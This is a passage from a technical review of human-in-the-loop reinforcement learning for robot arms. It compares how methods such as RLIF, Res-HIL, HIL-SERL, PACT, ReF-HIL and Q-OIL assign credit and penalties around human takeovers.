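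RLIF's response to false alarms is hard to interpret. Its success rate rises and falls, with intervals of ±14 to ±24 points, and ends close to where it began. Its average success rates at error rates of 20, 40 and 60 per cent are also identical in the two tests, although the intervals differ. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

These rates are low per step, even though they sound extreme. If a successful flight lasts 300 steps, a 99 per cent chance of at least one false alarm during the flight means about a 1.5 per cent chance at each step. The supervisor in RLIF's 2023 simulations interrupted 5 per cent of acceptable actions. That rate was tolerable because the interruptions were takeovers, after which the episode continued.

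### Spreading feedback over a reaction window

One remedy is to label the step where the mistake probably happened. Knox and Stone did this in TAMER, where a person watches an agent and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. The program learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts this feedback, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

TAMER does not bootstrap. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the feedback works as a direct label on recent behaviour. What remains is to work out which recent step the person meant. If f(x) is the probability density of a reaction delay of x seconds, a step that began t_i seconds ago and ended t_{i−1} seconds ago gets the credit

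c_i = ∫ f(x) dx, from t_{i−1} to t_i.

The credits add up to 1. The program adjusts Ĥ so that its average over the recent steps, weighted by credit, matches the feedback. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone spread the credit evenly over delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the key press comes at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

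The density is zero below 0.2 seconds because people can't react faster. By this standard, the person intervening can't be reacting to the step that RLIF penalises, because at ten commands a second that step begins only 0.1 seconds before they touch the mouse. RLIF relies on bootstrapping to spread the blame back to earlier steps.

Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents. Over 20 episodes, these agents collected more total reward than two versions of a standard reinforcement learner, although the version tuned for all 20 episodes had caught up after five. Knox and Stone did not compare TAMER with and without the window. Their other task, Tetris, did not need a window because it was slow enough for trainers to judge each move separately.

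Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the simple model behind Ĥ with a neural network and widened the window to between 0.2 and 4 seconds. Each step in the window contributes the loss

w [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²,

where h is the feedback and w is the probability that the person meant this step. In Atari Bowling, at about 20 frames a second, one key press applies to some 76 steps. Nine people trained agents for 15 minutes each, and six of the agents ended up better at the game than their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful in that time, but Warnell and colleagues attribute this to its simpler model. They did not test the window separately either.

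TAMER's trainers could also approve of good steps, which corrects the blame that harmless steps receive for being near a bad one. Takeovers signal only disapproval, so a method that spread their penalties over such a window would need to count silence as mild approval, as RLIF does with its zero rewards. TAMER, by contrast, ignores silence in case the trainer has stopped paying attention.

### A penalty that fades with distance

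*Res-HIL* keeps bootstrapping and spreads the penalty as well. It trains a small correction on top of a frozen imitation policy, with a task reward of 10 for success and −2 for failure. If the last autonomous step before a takeover is at time t, the rewards just before the takeover become

r̃_{t−i} = r_{t−i} − λρ^i, for i = 0, …, I − 1.

In the experiments, λ is 0.05, ρ is 0.6 and I is 3, so the penalties are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, counting back from the takeover. The arm receives seven commands a second, which makes the window about 0.43 seconds long. The penalty shrinks with distance because earlier steps are less likely to have caused the takeover. TAMER's window, by contrast, gives no weight to the newest step.

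Applied to the peg episode at ten commands a second, the rules label these steps directly:

| Rule | Steps that receive blame | Direct blame at step 20, the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF | 29 | None |
| *Res-HIL*, three steps | 27 to 29 | None |
| TAMER, 0.2 to 0.6 seconds | 24 to 27 | None |
| Deep TAMER, 0.2 to 4 seconds | 1 to 27 | The same as for every other step in the window |

A window long enough to include the mistake also covers the whole approach, including its harmless steps. RLIF and Res-HIL can still carry the penalty back to step 20 by bootstrapping, but TAMER can't.

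Spreading the penalty over several steps means bootstrapping has fewer steps to carry it back through. With ρ = 0.6 and the penalties scaled up so that the largest is 1, the steps out of E, D and C in the chain earn −1, −0.6 and −0.36. The slip's value becomes −1.539 instead of −0.729, and it gets some blame after two rounds of updates. But when the arm slips half the time, the value of approaching from P also falls, from −0.328 to −0.693, which roughly doubles the incentive to stay away. If the arm tries to recover at D and the operator takes over anyway, the attempt gets a penalty too.

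Res-HIL guards against this by keeping the penalties small, at a total of 0.098 per takeover, about a hundredth of the reward for success. Only the first K takeovers in an episode are penalised, with K set to 2. The drawback of this cap is that the same mistake is penalised early in an episode but not after the second takeover, and the critic isn't given the number of takeovers so far.

On five tasks with a real robot arm, *Res-HIL* reports final success rates of 88 to 100 per cent after at most 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL, which has no intervention penalty, came close to those rates on two peg tasks and on fitting a lid into an opening, but never succeeded at either version of a cable-routing task. Since HIL-SERL also lacks the frozen imitation policy, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

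An ablation on the easier peg task comes closer to isolating the penalty's effect. The full method reached 100 per cent success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92 per cent after 30 minutes, had not converged and still needed regular human help. Without the term that trains it to copy the human's corrections, it reached only 20 per cent. The penalty clearly helped on this task, mainly by speeding up learning, but copying mattered more.

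That difference is surprisingly large, given that with a discount of 0.97, finishing one step later lowers the return by 0.3 near the goal, three times the whole penalty for a takeover. The effect may be this large because the penalty matters most early in training, before the critic has learned much from successes. The ablation removed the penalty as a whole. Nobody tested the decay, the window length or the cap separately, or compared penalising three steps with penalising one, as RLIF does.

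*ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, tested where to put the penalty, although its default position is after the human takes over rather than before. People first need a moment to align themselves with the robot's posture, and the method applies the penalty once they have done so. On a whiteboard-wiping task, with a long planning horizon for the critic, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65 to 50 per cent. *ROVE* attributes the drop to counting the adjustment movements as part of the recovery. The test covers a single task and gives no margin of error, but it changes only the timing of the penalty.

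### Keeping the whole range of outcomes

GAINS leaves the penalty where RLIF puts it, at −1 on the step before a takeover, and changes the critic. Zhang and colleagues treat the operator as partly random and dependent on history. For one state and action, many sequences of future interventions ξ are possible, and the return Z, the discounted sum of future rewards, has the distribution

p(Z | s, a) = Σ_ξ p(ξ | s, a) p(Z | s, a, ξ).

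GAINS uses two distributional critics. Each estimates 25 quantiles of the return, from the worst outcomes to the best, whereas an ordinary critic estimates only the average. When GAINS bootstraps, it discards the highest of their estimates to avoid overestimating the return.

During training, the robot samples several candidate actions from its policy and executes the one with the highest average over the lower quantiles of predicted return. Suppose one action returns 8 if the operator doesn't step in and 4 if the operator does, with equal probability, and another always returns 5.5. An ordinary critic ranks the risky action higher because its average return is 6. Averaged over the lower half of outcomes, the risky action scores 4 and the safe one still scores 5.5, so the robot executes the safe one.

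This makes the robot cautious where the operator is unpredictable, but it doesn't move blame to the right step. At state G, a distributional critic would represent two possible outcomes, −1 and 0, instead of their average. The slip at A would still rank above the correct move, both on average and in the lower half of the distribution. Caution can also strengthen the incentive to stay away. GAINS offsets this with a reward of 10 for success and, on real robots, a penalty of 0.05 per step. With its discount of 0.97, waiting for 50 steps adds up to a penalty of about 1.3, more than the penalty for a takeover.

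On a long simulated task of pushing three boxes to their targets, GAINS succeeded 94 per cent of the time and RLIF about 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues gave RLIF the same task reward and safety penalties as GAINS, so those can't explain the gap. On a real robot arm, RLIF did poorly at inserting a USB plug. They think this was because the operator's view was blocked and interventions came late or in the wrong places.

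Their ablations, all on the box task, separate the components better than those of the other methods:

- Without the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4 points, and the robot committed 28 more safety violations over the whole of training.
- With an ordinary critic in place of the distributional one, success also fell clearly.
- Without a change to the loss function that lets the large success reward have its full effect on the critic, success fell by 30.7 points.

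The largest effect thus comes from a component that has little to do with inconsistent operators. The distributional critic helps, but Zhang and colleagues never varied how consistent the interventions were. Returns also vary because the robot acts randomly and only sometimes succeeds, and a distributional critic could help with that even if the operator were perfectly consistent. Testing both critics with a program that always intervenes at the same point would show whether the benefit depends on inconsistent interventions.

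### Giving the operator rules

An easier remedy is to have people intervene more consistently. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions strongly affects how fast robots learn, including those trained with HIL-SERL, and proposes a procedure for operators. If the robot strays badly, the operator should let it explore until time runs out. After five failed episodes in a row, the operator should control the robot for the whole of the next one. According to the paper, people can't follow this procedure strictly.

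It would also be a poor fit for RLIF. The worst episodes would have no takeover, so every step in them would earn 0, the highest reward available. The sixth episode would have no autonomous step to penalise before the takeover. A method that learns from the penalty benefits from consistent timing only if the operator consistently steps in when the robot does badly.

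## How a human rescue gives credit to the mistake before it

An intervention penalty lowers the value of the steps before a takeover, but a task reward can raise it. If a sideways command jams the peg and the peg goes in after the operator frees it, the record contains the sideways command followed, a few seconds later, by a reward. A critic trained on such records may learn to assign a high value to the sideways command.

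### A reward for success and no penalty

HIL-SERL, the baseline for most of the recent methods, has a task reward but no intervention penalty. Luo and colleagues describe only one penalty, a small one that discourages needless gripper movements in grasping tasks.

HIL-SERL uses takeovers only as training data. It samples the operator's steps more heavily than the robot's own, so the learner trains on the rescue more often than on the mistake that led to it.

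Rescues are valuable as data. With them, HIL-SERL succeeded in every evaluation trial on every task, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. When Luo and colleagues replaced the rescues with extra demonstrations, giving the robot 200 instead of the usual 20 to 30, it succeeded 48 per cent of the time at inserting a memory card and never at assembling a car dashboard.

But Luo and colleagues also warn operators not to keep giving long, sparse interventions that end in success, because these make the critic overestimate values, especially early in training, and learning can become unstable. This advice is hard to follow at the start, when the policy is still immature and they report giving long, sparse interventions themselves.

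### What a rescue is worth

The simplest way to see the problem is to value each action by its observed return, the discounted reward that followed it in the record. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount of 0.95, the sideways command at step 20 of the peg episode has an observed return of 0.95^24, or 0.292, because success comes at step 44. Step 29, where the arm was pressing uselessly on the rim, has a higher return of 0.463 because it was closer to the end. If nobody had rescued the episode, both steps would have a return of 0.

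Now suppose the arm has two options near the hole:

- It can make a clumsy move that provokes a takeover. The operator always rescues the episode, and success comes 10 steps later. The return is 0.95^10 = 0.599.
- It can try alone. It succeeds 40 per cent of the time, after 8 steps, and otherwise runs out of time. The average return is 0.4 × 0.95^8 = 0.265.

The observed return from provoking a rescue is more than twice the return from trying to do the task alone. The arm would have to succeed alone about 90 per cent of the time before trying had the higher return. It can learn to favour the clumsy move without any notion of a human helper, because that move has been followed by higher returns.

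An intervention penalty can reverse this preference if it exceeds 0.333 (0.599 − 0.265, calculated before rounding). This is the best case for penalising takeovers, because the penalty falls on the action that caused the trouble and a failure without a takeover is not penalised. If the takeover comes five steps after the clumsy move, the penalty must exceed 0.43, because discounting reduces its effect on the value of that move.

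### A penalty that is too large

The penalty also has an upper limit. Consider a beginner that draws a takeover in 80 per cent of its approaches to the hole and succeeds in 8 steps in the rest. With a penalty of c, an approach is worth

0.8 × (0.599 − c) + 0.2 × 0.663 = 0.612 − 0.8c.

This falls below zero once c exceeds about 0.765. An arm that idles away from the hole earns zero if nobody takes over from it, so idling is better above that value of c.

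| Penalty | Provoke a rescue | Try alone | Beginner's approach | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.599 | 0.265 | 0.612 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.399 | 0.265 | 0.452 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.265 | 0.212 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.401 | 0.265 | −0.188 | 0 |

In this example, only a penalty between 0.333 and 0.765 works as intended. If RLIF's penalty of 1 were added to a success reward of 1, the arm would do better to idle until fewer than about 62 per cent of its approaches led to a takeover.

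The range of usable penalties also changes as the arm learns. If the arm never succeeds alone and a human takes over on every approach, there is no usable range, because both limits are 0.599. A penalty that suits a half-trained arm can therefore be wrong for the same arm earlier in training.

GAINS and Res-HIL combine a task reward with penalties of about a tenth and a hundredth of the reward for success, respectively. At their discount of 0.97, the lower limit on the penalty in this example would be about 42 per cent of that reward. If their critics learned observed returns, both penalties would be too small to stop the arm from preferring a rescue.

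### What a one-step critic learns from a rescue

HIL-SERL's critic bootstraps from the action the current policy would take in the next state, regardless of what the human did there, so it does not learn observed returns.

At step 30 of the peg episode, the operator lifted the peg, but the policy would have kept pressing, so the target for step 29 uses the value of pressing. If pressing never leads to a reward, that value is 0, and so are the targets for steps 20 to 28. The critic can give the operator's lift a high value in the same state without passing any of that value back to the mistake.

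The same holds in the two-option example. Let q be the probability that the policy could complete the ten-step recovery by itself. An accurate one-step critic values the clumsy move at 0.599q. If q = 0, the clumsy move is worth nothing and trying alone is worth 0.265, so the critic ranks the two options correctly without any penalty.

Once q rises above 0.44, the clumsy move ranks above the arm's usual attempt. The credit is then deserved, because the arm would do better by making the clumsy move and recovering. A high ranking for the clumsy move may therefore mean that the policy has learned to recover, rather than that credit has leaked back from the rescue.

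HIL-SERL's policies learn recoveries. When parts jam in the dashboard task, the robot quickly lifts both arms to break contact and approaches again. When someone forces a gripper open, it grasps the object again. For a robot with these skills, a slip wastes a few steps rather than the whole episode. Avoiding the slip is still better, because a clean insertion in 8 steps has a value of 0.663, compared with 0.599 for a slip with a recovery.

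The intervention rates are also evidence against a serious leak of credit to mistakes in HIL-SERL. They fell to zero on the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plot them, whereas a robot that had learned to provoke rescues would have kept provoking them. However, Luo and colleagues seem to have intervened themselves, and they knew which kinds of takeover to avoid.

### When success does leak

The mistake gets credit for the rescue if the critic's target spans more than one step. Suppose the target sums the rewards over ten steps, then adds the critic's estimate for the policy's action in the state reached. For steps 28 and 29, the ten steps cover the rest of the takeover, so the estimate is for a state with the peg already centred. Both steps consist of pressing on the rim, and both get a high target. The critic learns that pressing on the rim is valuable, and bootstrapping carries this value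 back to step 20.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, deliberately train the critic on the full observed return. They think HIL-SERL makes too little use of interventions because its critic bases its estimates on what the policy would do next. Their critic scores short sequences of actions. For each state, the program compares the policy's action with a recorded one and trains the policy to copy whichever scores higher.

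By the arithmetic above, this critic should favour mistakes that led to rescues. Yet Wang and Wang report 99 per cent success on a real USB insertion task after 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL needed about five hours to reach 100 per cent, so the leak evidently didn't stop the robot from learning. A slip followed by a rescue takes longer than a clean insertion, so it loses its advantage once clean insertions are reliable, and fast early progress may make them reliable before the leak does much harm. This explanation is a guess, because Wang and Wang have not yet reported their planned comparison of the two kinds of critic.

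A one-step critic can also credit the mistake, through generalisation. In the state before step 30, the record contains only the operator's lift, and a neural network with few examples may give lifting and pressing similar values, so pressing gets credit for the lift's success. More data will correct the error, but slowly. If pressing leaves the arm where it was, the target for pressing is the critic's current estimate for pressing multiplied by the discount of 0.95, so an overestimate takes about 14 rounds of updates to halve. With a discount of 0.98, it takes about 34.

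This may explain the warning about long interventions. If most early successes come from human steps, the critic is trained on many examples of high value and few of what happens when the robot continues alone. The same concern applies to rewarding the human's steps directly, and Teegavarapu and colleagues use separate critics to keep such a bonus from being credited to the actions that triggered the takeover.

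### PACT: lowering the target before a takeover

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that existing methods pass the final success back through every step of a rescued episode, including the mistake. This is too strong as a general statement, because the target the paper gives for these methods is the one-step target, which uses the policy's own next action.

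Their measurements are more persuasive than the argument. In episodes that a human had rescued, they compared the critic's estimates for the robot's poor steps with the observed return. HIL-SERL's estimates were too high on all five tasks, by 0.019 to 0.114. The observed return already includes the success that the human brought about, so the critic gave these steps even more credit than they would get if the rescue counted in full. These episodes also all ended in success, so a critic that allowed for the chance of failure should have given estimates below the observed returns.

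By then the policy may have learned to recover faster than the operator did, in which case the high estimates were right. Letting the robot continue from the same states without help would show whether it had, but Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

The PACT method splits a rescued episode into normal, poor and human steps, and changes the critic's targets only for the poor steps.

1. Before training, a progress model learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far along the task is, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Its main training label is simply the share of the demonstration that has elapsed.
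2. After a rescued episode, the program looks for the last place before the takeover where estimated progress falls by more than 0.045 within four steps. The poor segment starts there. It ends when progress begins to rise for three steps in a row or, failing that, just before the takeover.
3. At the takeover, the program compares the critic's values for the human's action a_h and the action a_π that the policy would have taken:

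   A = max(Q(s, a_π) − Q(s, a_h), 0).

4. It subtracts w(t)A from the target of each step in the poor segment. The weight w(t) rises from 0.05 at the start of the segment to 1 at the end.

Suppose the critic assigns a value of 0.6 to pressing and 0.5 to lifting. The human evidently preferred lifting, so A is 0.1. The target for the last poor step falls by 0.1, while the target for the first falls by only 0.005.

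Comparing values at the takeover makes sense for a one-step critic, because credit for success passes back through the value of the policy's next action. But the correction misses many cases of misplaced credit. If the critic values lifting at 0.63 and pressing at 0.58, it ranks them correctly and A is 0, even though pressing may be worth nothing. The weights are also odd if the aim is to blame the original mistake, which is likely to be near the start of the segment. Liu and colleagues chose them because early steps may be harmless exploration. The progress model detects drops in progress, so it may miss an arm that merely stalls.

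PACT also trains the policy directly. At each takeover, it moves the policy's action towards the human's and away from the one the policy would have taken. The table compares PACT with HIL-SERL on a real robot arm.

| Task | HIL-SERL success | PACT success | HIL-SERL steps under human control | PACT steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | 43.6% | 19.1% |
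| Insert a block | 73% | 90% | 45.3% | 32.5% |
| Pick up a banana | 67% | 95% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Pick and place | 55% | 70% | 54.9% | 36.6% |
| Move a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 47.2% |
| Average | 58.0% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |

PACT was better on every task, and average training time fell from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. The hardest task accounts for over two-fifths of the gain in success. Without that task, the average success rate rises from 70 to 87.5 per cent with PACT.

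Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of PACT separately on the block task. After 30 minutes, the full method succeeded 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the correction to the critic and 80 per cent without the direct training of the policy.

The correction to the critic therefore matters a good deal on this task, but that doesn't establish that it works by keeping credit for the rescue from reaching the earlier mistake. The correction lowers the targets of the steps before a takeover, as an intervention penalty does, and it could help for the same reason even if no credit had reached them. PACT's estimates for the poor steps ended up 0.042 to 0.152 below the observed return. This is the right direction if the policy could not have recovered alone, but the correct values are unknown.

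### Withholding the outcome

Another remedy is to exclude the steps before a takeover from credit assignment. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements.

If the robot finishes an episode without help, every step is labelled with the outcome, success or failure. If a human intervened, only the robot's steps after the human last handed back control get that label. In the peg episode, steps 38 to 44 are labelled successful. Steps 1 to 29 get no label, which keeps the critic from crediting the mistake at step 20 with the success but discards the 19 good approach steps before it. The human's steps serve as examples to copy.

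One part of the critic learns from these labels to predict the probability of success. A second part learns only from successful steps, including the human's, to predict how many steps remain until success. The program then gives more weight to copying the robot's own successful actions if they raised the predicted probability of success. When success is already likely, the weight depends mainly on whether an action saved time.

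Withholding labels from rescued attempts makes the robot look better than it is, because most of those attempts would have failed. Fang and colleagues don't discuss this side effect. In their experiments, the operator took over in about half of the failing attempts and completed the task, which left no robot steps after the handover to label. If the robot would succeed in 40 of 100 attempts and the operator rescues 30 of the other 60, removing the rescued attempts raises the robot's measured success rate from 40% to about 57% (40 of 70).

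| Labelling | Successes | Failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescues at all | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Every attempt gets its final outcome | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Only attempts that the robot finished | 40 | 30 | 57% |

The rule removes a little under half of the inflation. Letting some attempts fail is an important part of the procedure, because if the operator rescued every failing attempt, only successes would remain and the critic could not learn that the robot's actions can lead to failure.

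Fang and colleagues tested their method on three two-armed tasks with soft objects, such as putting a marker into a pencil pouch and zipping it up. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded 36, 44 and 12 per cent of the time on the three tasks. After an initial phase of practice, with the same budget for every method, policies trained with their method reached 60, 78 and 22 per cent. With further rounds, the best versions reached 92, 88 and 38 per cent.

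No experiment changes the labelling rule alone, so its contribution is unknown. The closest baseline lacks the rule, but it also discards actions below a threshold, whereas the new method gives actions graded weights.

### ReF-HIL: raising the value of the human's actions

The one-step critic protects against leaks, but it passes credit for a successful rescue back through the human's steps only as far as the policy could repeat them. Early in training the policy can repeat very little, so the critic may give an excellent correction almost no value. *ReF-HIL* argues that PACT's comparison doesn't solve this. A critic that values lifting at 0.05 and pressing at 0.02 ranks them correctly, but such low values do little to steer the arm toward the hole.

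*ReF-HIL* therefore trains a second learner with IQL, mainly on demonstrations and on takeovers that ended in success. This learner supplies a reference action for each state and an estimate of its value. The main critic splits its own estimate in two:

Q(s, a) = B(s) + D(s, a).

B(s) is the value of the reference action in state s, and D(s, a) is how much better or worse action a is. By construction, D is 0 for the reference action. Training then pushes the two parts in different directions:

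- If B(s) falls below the second learner's estimate, a loss pushes it up. There is no loss for exceeding the estimate.
- For up to ten of the robot's steps before each takeover, another loss pushes D down until the robot's action is worse than the reference action by at least the cost of one step.

In the peg episode, the window reaches ten steps back from the takeover, to step 20, so it happens to include the mistake. The correction lowers the score of the sideways command relative to a better action in the same state, without changing B, the value of being in that state. An ordinary penalty lowers both the command's score and B, which is how it can teach an arm to idle.

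*ReF-HIL* also deliberately lets some credit for success reach the mistake. When its critic bootstraps, it uses either the policy's next action or the reference action, whichever has the higher estimated value. In the state before step 30, the reference action would probably be to lift the peg, so pressing at step 29 gets credit for a lift that the policy might not make. The loss on D then has to remove that credit. If the operator reacts so late that the mistake falls outside the ten-step window, the credit remains.

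To show that human guidance corrects undervaluation, *ReF-HIL* compares critics on one successful run of a cable-routing task. After about five minutes of training, the critic's values were off by 0.648 on average without the guidance and by 0.136 with the full method. But the run came from a policy late in training. The policy at five minutes could not have completed the task, so low values were a fair estimate of how well it would do, though they gave it little indication of how to improve.

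*ReF-HIL* reports final success rates of 91.7 to 100 per cent on five tasks with a real arm. Removing the guidance lowered success on every task, including a drop from 95 to 46.7 per cent on cable routing. That ablation removes three things at once: the support for human actions, the correction before takeovers and the special treatment of states that the operator marked as unrecoverable. It therefore can't show whether the robot gained more from higher values for the rescue or from lower values for the mistake.

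HIL-SERL averaged about 5 per cent success on these tasks, compared with 58 per cent in the PACT experiments and 100 per cent in its developers' own. The tasks, robots and operators differed between the experiments. Training time also differed, as *ReF-HIL* reached 90 per cent success within 18 to 63 minutes, while HIL-SERL's developers usually trained for longer. Because HIL-SERL's results vary so much, a large lead over it is weak evidence that leaked success caused its low success rate.

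## The penalty compared with other uses of an intervention

A learner can also use the operator's steps and ignore the robot's steps before the takeover. The main alternatives to RLIF differ in which steps the policy copies and in what they add to the critic. In the peg episode, the mistake came at step 20, the arm pressed on the rim until step 29, and the operator steered from step 30 to step 37.

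### Copying some steps more than others

Sirius, the method in *Robot Learning on the Job*, learns only by imitation but gives each step a weight. As *Res-HIL* describes it, Sirius treats a fixed number of robot steps before each takeover as poor and gives them a weight of zero. The operator's steps get extra weight. The policy also copies the robot's remaining steps, assuming the operator would have stopped any bad ones. With a window of ten steps, Sirius would ignore steps 20 to 29 of the peg episode and copy all the others.

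A weight of zero removes the sideways command from the examples but doesn't teach the policy to avoid it. If the policy already favours that command near the hole, only other examples from similar states can change this. RLIF's penalty can lower the command's value directly, provided that bootstrapping carries the penalty back nine steps. Sirius has the advantage that it can't learn to stay away from the hole to avoid a penalty, but it will still copy hovering if nobody interrupts the arm.

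*π∗0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, keeps the bad steps when improving a large vision-language-action model with the model's own attempts and people's corrections. According to *ROVE*, which uses this method as a baseline, a critic estimates the advantage of each short sequence of actions, meaning how much better or worse it turned out than expected. The policy then learns to reproduce the actions together with a label for their advantage, and at run time it receives the label for good ones. The sideways command could stay in the data as an example of a bad action, if the critic correctly estimates that it made success less likely.

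*ROVE*'s version of the recipe treats every human segment as good once the person has adjusted to the robot's posture. That is generous, because about 30 per cent of the takeovers that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded left the robot further from success.

### Changing what the critic prefers

Proxy value propagation (PVP) uses human corrections to train the critic without a task reward. Peng, Mo and colleagues introduced it in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2023). While the human steers, the program also records the action that the policy would have taken. It pushes the critic's value for the human's action towards +1 and its value for the policy's action towards −1. Ordinary bootstrapping, with a reward of 0, then spreads these values to other steps.

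At step 30, PVP would assign +1 to lifting the peg and −1 to continuing to press. RLIF penalises the press the robot made at step 29, while PVP penalises the one it was about to make. PVP also gives the robot a better action at each of the operator's eight steps.

However, the high values can spread back to the mistake. Once the policy has learned to lift the peg at step 30, that state has a value near 1. With a discount of 0.99, bootstrapping then gives the sideways command at step 20 a value of about 0.90. A clean approach that needed no takeover has no +1 label after it, so the critic could rank it below the mistake. This follows from the loss, but none of the PVP experiments discussed here measures how often it happens.

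HACO, from Li, Peng and Zhou's *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), combines a ranking of this kind with an intervention cost, which Korkmaz and Bıyık describe as an extra term in the learning objective to minimise interventions. One critic learns to value the human's actions above the agent's, a second estimates the future cost of interventions, and the policy maximises the first value minus the second. The cost grows with the angle between the agent's action and the human's, so a slight disagreement is penalised only slightly, whereas RLIF penalises every takeover by 1.

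A cost still needs a suitable size, and the right size can change as the robot learns. One alternative is to set a limit of N interventions per episode and let the program adjust the cost. It maximises

task reward − λ(interventions − N),

and raises λ while the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues studied limits on interventions in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021), but with the roles reversed: a program steps in to help a person who is steering. That program decides for itself how often to step in. A supervised robot can meet a limit only by behaving in a way that its operator tolerates, so a strict limit could also teach it to hover.

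### Imitation plus task reward

The simplest combination, usually called BC+RL, adds behavioural cloning to ordinary reinforcement learning. The critic learns from the task reward alone, and the policy minimises

−Q(s, π(s)) − λ log π(a_h | s_h),

averaged over the data, where a_h is an action that the human took in state s_h. The first term favours actions that the critic values, and the second favours copying the human. The mistake at step 20 gets no special treatment.

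The copying term helps most at the start of training, when the critic's estimates are poor. Later it can hold the policy to a clumsy correction even though the critic's estimates now favour a better action. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* therefore replaces the fixed λ with a weight that the program learns separately for each state.

*ReF-HIL* removes the pull towards human actions inside a region that it calls the Human Action Fence. A network learns a score for how close an action is to those people took in similar states. Any action that scores at least 90 per cent as high as the reference action is inside the fence, and there the policy simply follows the critic. Outside, the method replaces the critic's estimate with

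B(s) − (c + ‖a − a_ref‖²),

where B(s) is the value of the reference action a_ref and c is the cost of one step. An action outside the fence therefore always scores below the reference action, and the further away it is, the more strongly the policy moves back. The robot can improve on the human's correction, but only by actions that resemble it.

### Q-OIL: a bonus for human steps

Teegavarapu and colleagues propose Q-OIL, which starts from BC+RL and adds a small positive reward b to every step the human takes. They had found from their recordings that corrections are often poor, so they treat a correction as a hint about where to explore. The bonus makes an action look slightly better than its results justify, so the policy tries it more often.

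The method trains two critics on the same steps. The task critic Q_TD learns in the usual way from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic Q_Opt adds the bonus if the human acted, but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

r + b + γQ_TD(s', π(s')).

The policy maximises Q_Opt and also copies the human's actions, with a weight of 0.1. At b = 0, the method is the same as BC+RL. In the simulated tasks, b was 0.025 and success earned a reward of 1.

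With enough data, the two critics differ by

Q_Opt(s, a) − Q_TD(s, a) = b × h(s, a),

where h(s, a) is the share of recorded visits to that state and action in which the human was in control. At b = 0.025, the bonus can make up for at most two or three steps of delay near the goal, because each step of delay costs 1 per cent. It can tip the choice between two similar actions, but it can't make a hopeless one look good.

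Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself, because human steps become a smaller share of the buffer as interventions become rarer. The formula partly supports this. Once the robot lifts the peg without help, its own lifts earn no bonus, and h falls for that action. But if only the operator has ever taken an action, h stays at 1 for that action however large the buffer grows, although such rare examples may have little influence on a neural network. The copying term doesn't fade, because its weight is fixed.

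### Why the bonus needs a second critic

RLIF depends on bootstrapping to propagate its penalty back to the mistake. A bonus on human steps must not propagate back, because it would reward the steps just before them, which made the operator take over.

If a single critic learned from both the task reward and the bonus, the operator's eight steps in the peg episode would carry a total discounted bonus of 0.193. Once the policy had learned to repeat the operator's actions, bootstrapping would pass that bonus back, and 0.175 of it would reach the sideways command at step 20.

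| Action at step 20 | Success comes after | Task value | Value with the bonus in a single critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command that keeps the peg centred | 8 steps | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| Sideways command, then the recovery | 24 steps | 0.786 | 0.960 |

With one critic, the mistake becomes the better choice. With two critics, the operator's steps still get their bonus, but the sideways command keeps its task value of 0.786 in both.

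The robot also never receives the bonus that the single critic predicts, because the bonus applies only to human steps. The robot's own attempts would gradually correct the critic's estimate, but until then the policy would keep steering towards trouble.

Teegavarapu and colleagues show the effect in a 20-by-20 grid, where an agent uses simple Q-learning to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal and a noisy expert sometimes intervenes. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal. When they used two critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal and the agent learned an efficient route.

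A loop could explain why the agent gets stuck, though the published example doesn't trace its path. Suppose the noisy expert once moved the agent from one square to the next and later moved it back. Both moves carry a bonus, so a single critic can assign a value of up to b/(1 − γ) to going back and forth. With the settings from the simulated robot tasks, that is 0.025/0.01 = 2.5, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1.

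They then varied the bonus b from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated manipulation tasks. With two critics, the success rate stayed about the same across this range, but with one critic it fell as the bonus grew. By the loop calculation, a bonus of 0.5 could look as valuable as 50 successes.

The flat result with two critics also suggests that the size of the bonus hardly matters. A bonus of 0.01, the value lost to a single step of delay near the goal, must already provide most of what the bonus adds to BC+RL. That is plausible if the critic's values for neighbouring actions are almost equal, as they were in the human recordings.

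### Q-OIL and RLIF with people in control

The most direct test of RLIF with people since 2023 is a set of 48 runs by Teegavarapu and colleagues, covering four people, six methods and two tasks. They also used these runs to check their simulated supervisors. In Lift, the arm picks up an object, and in Can, it picks up a can and puts it where it belongs. Each run lasted 8,000 steps on Lift and 12,000 on Can, which is the longer task and can take around 400 steps per episode.

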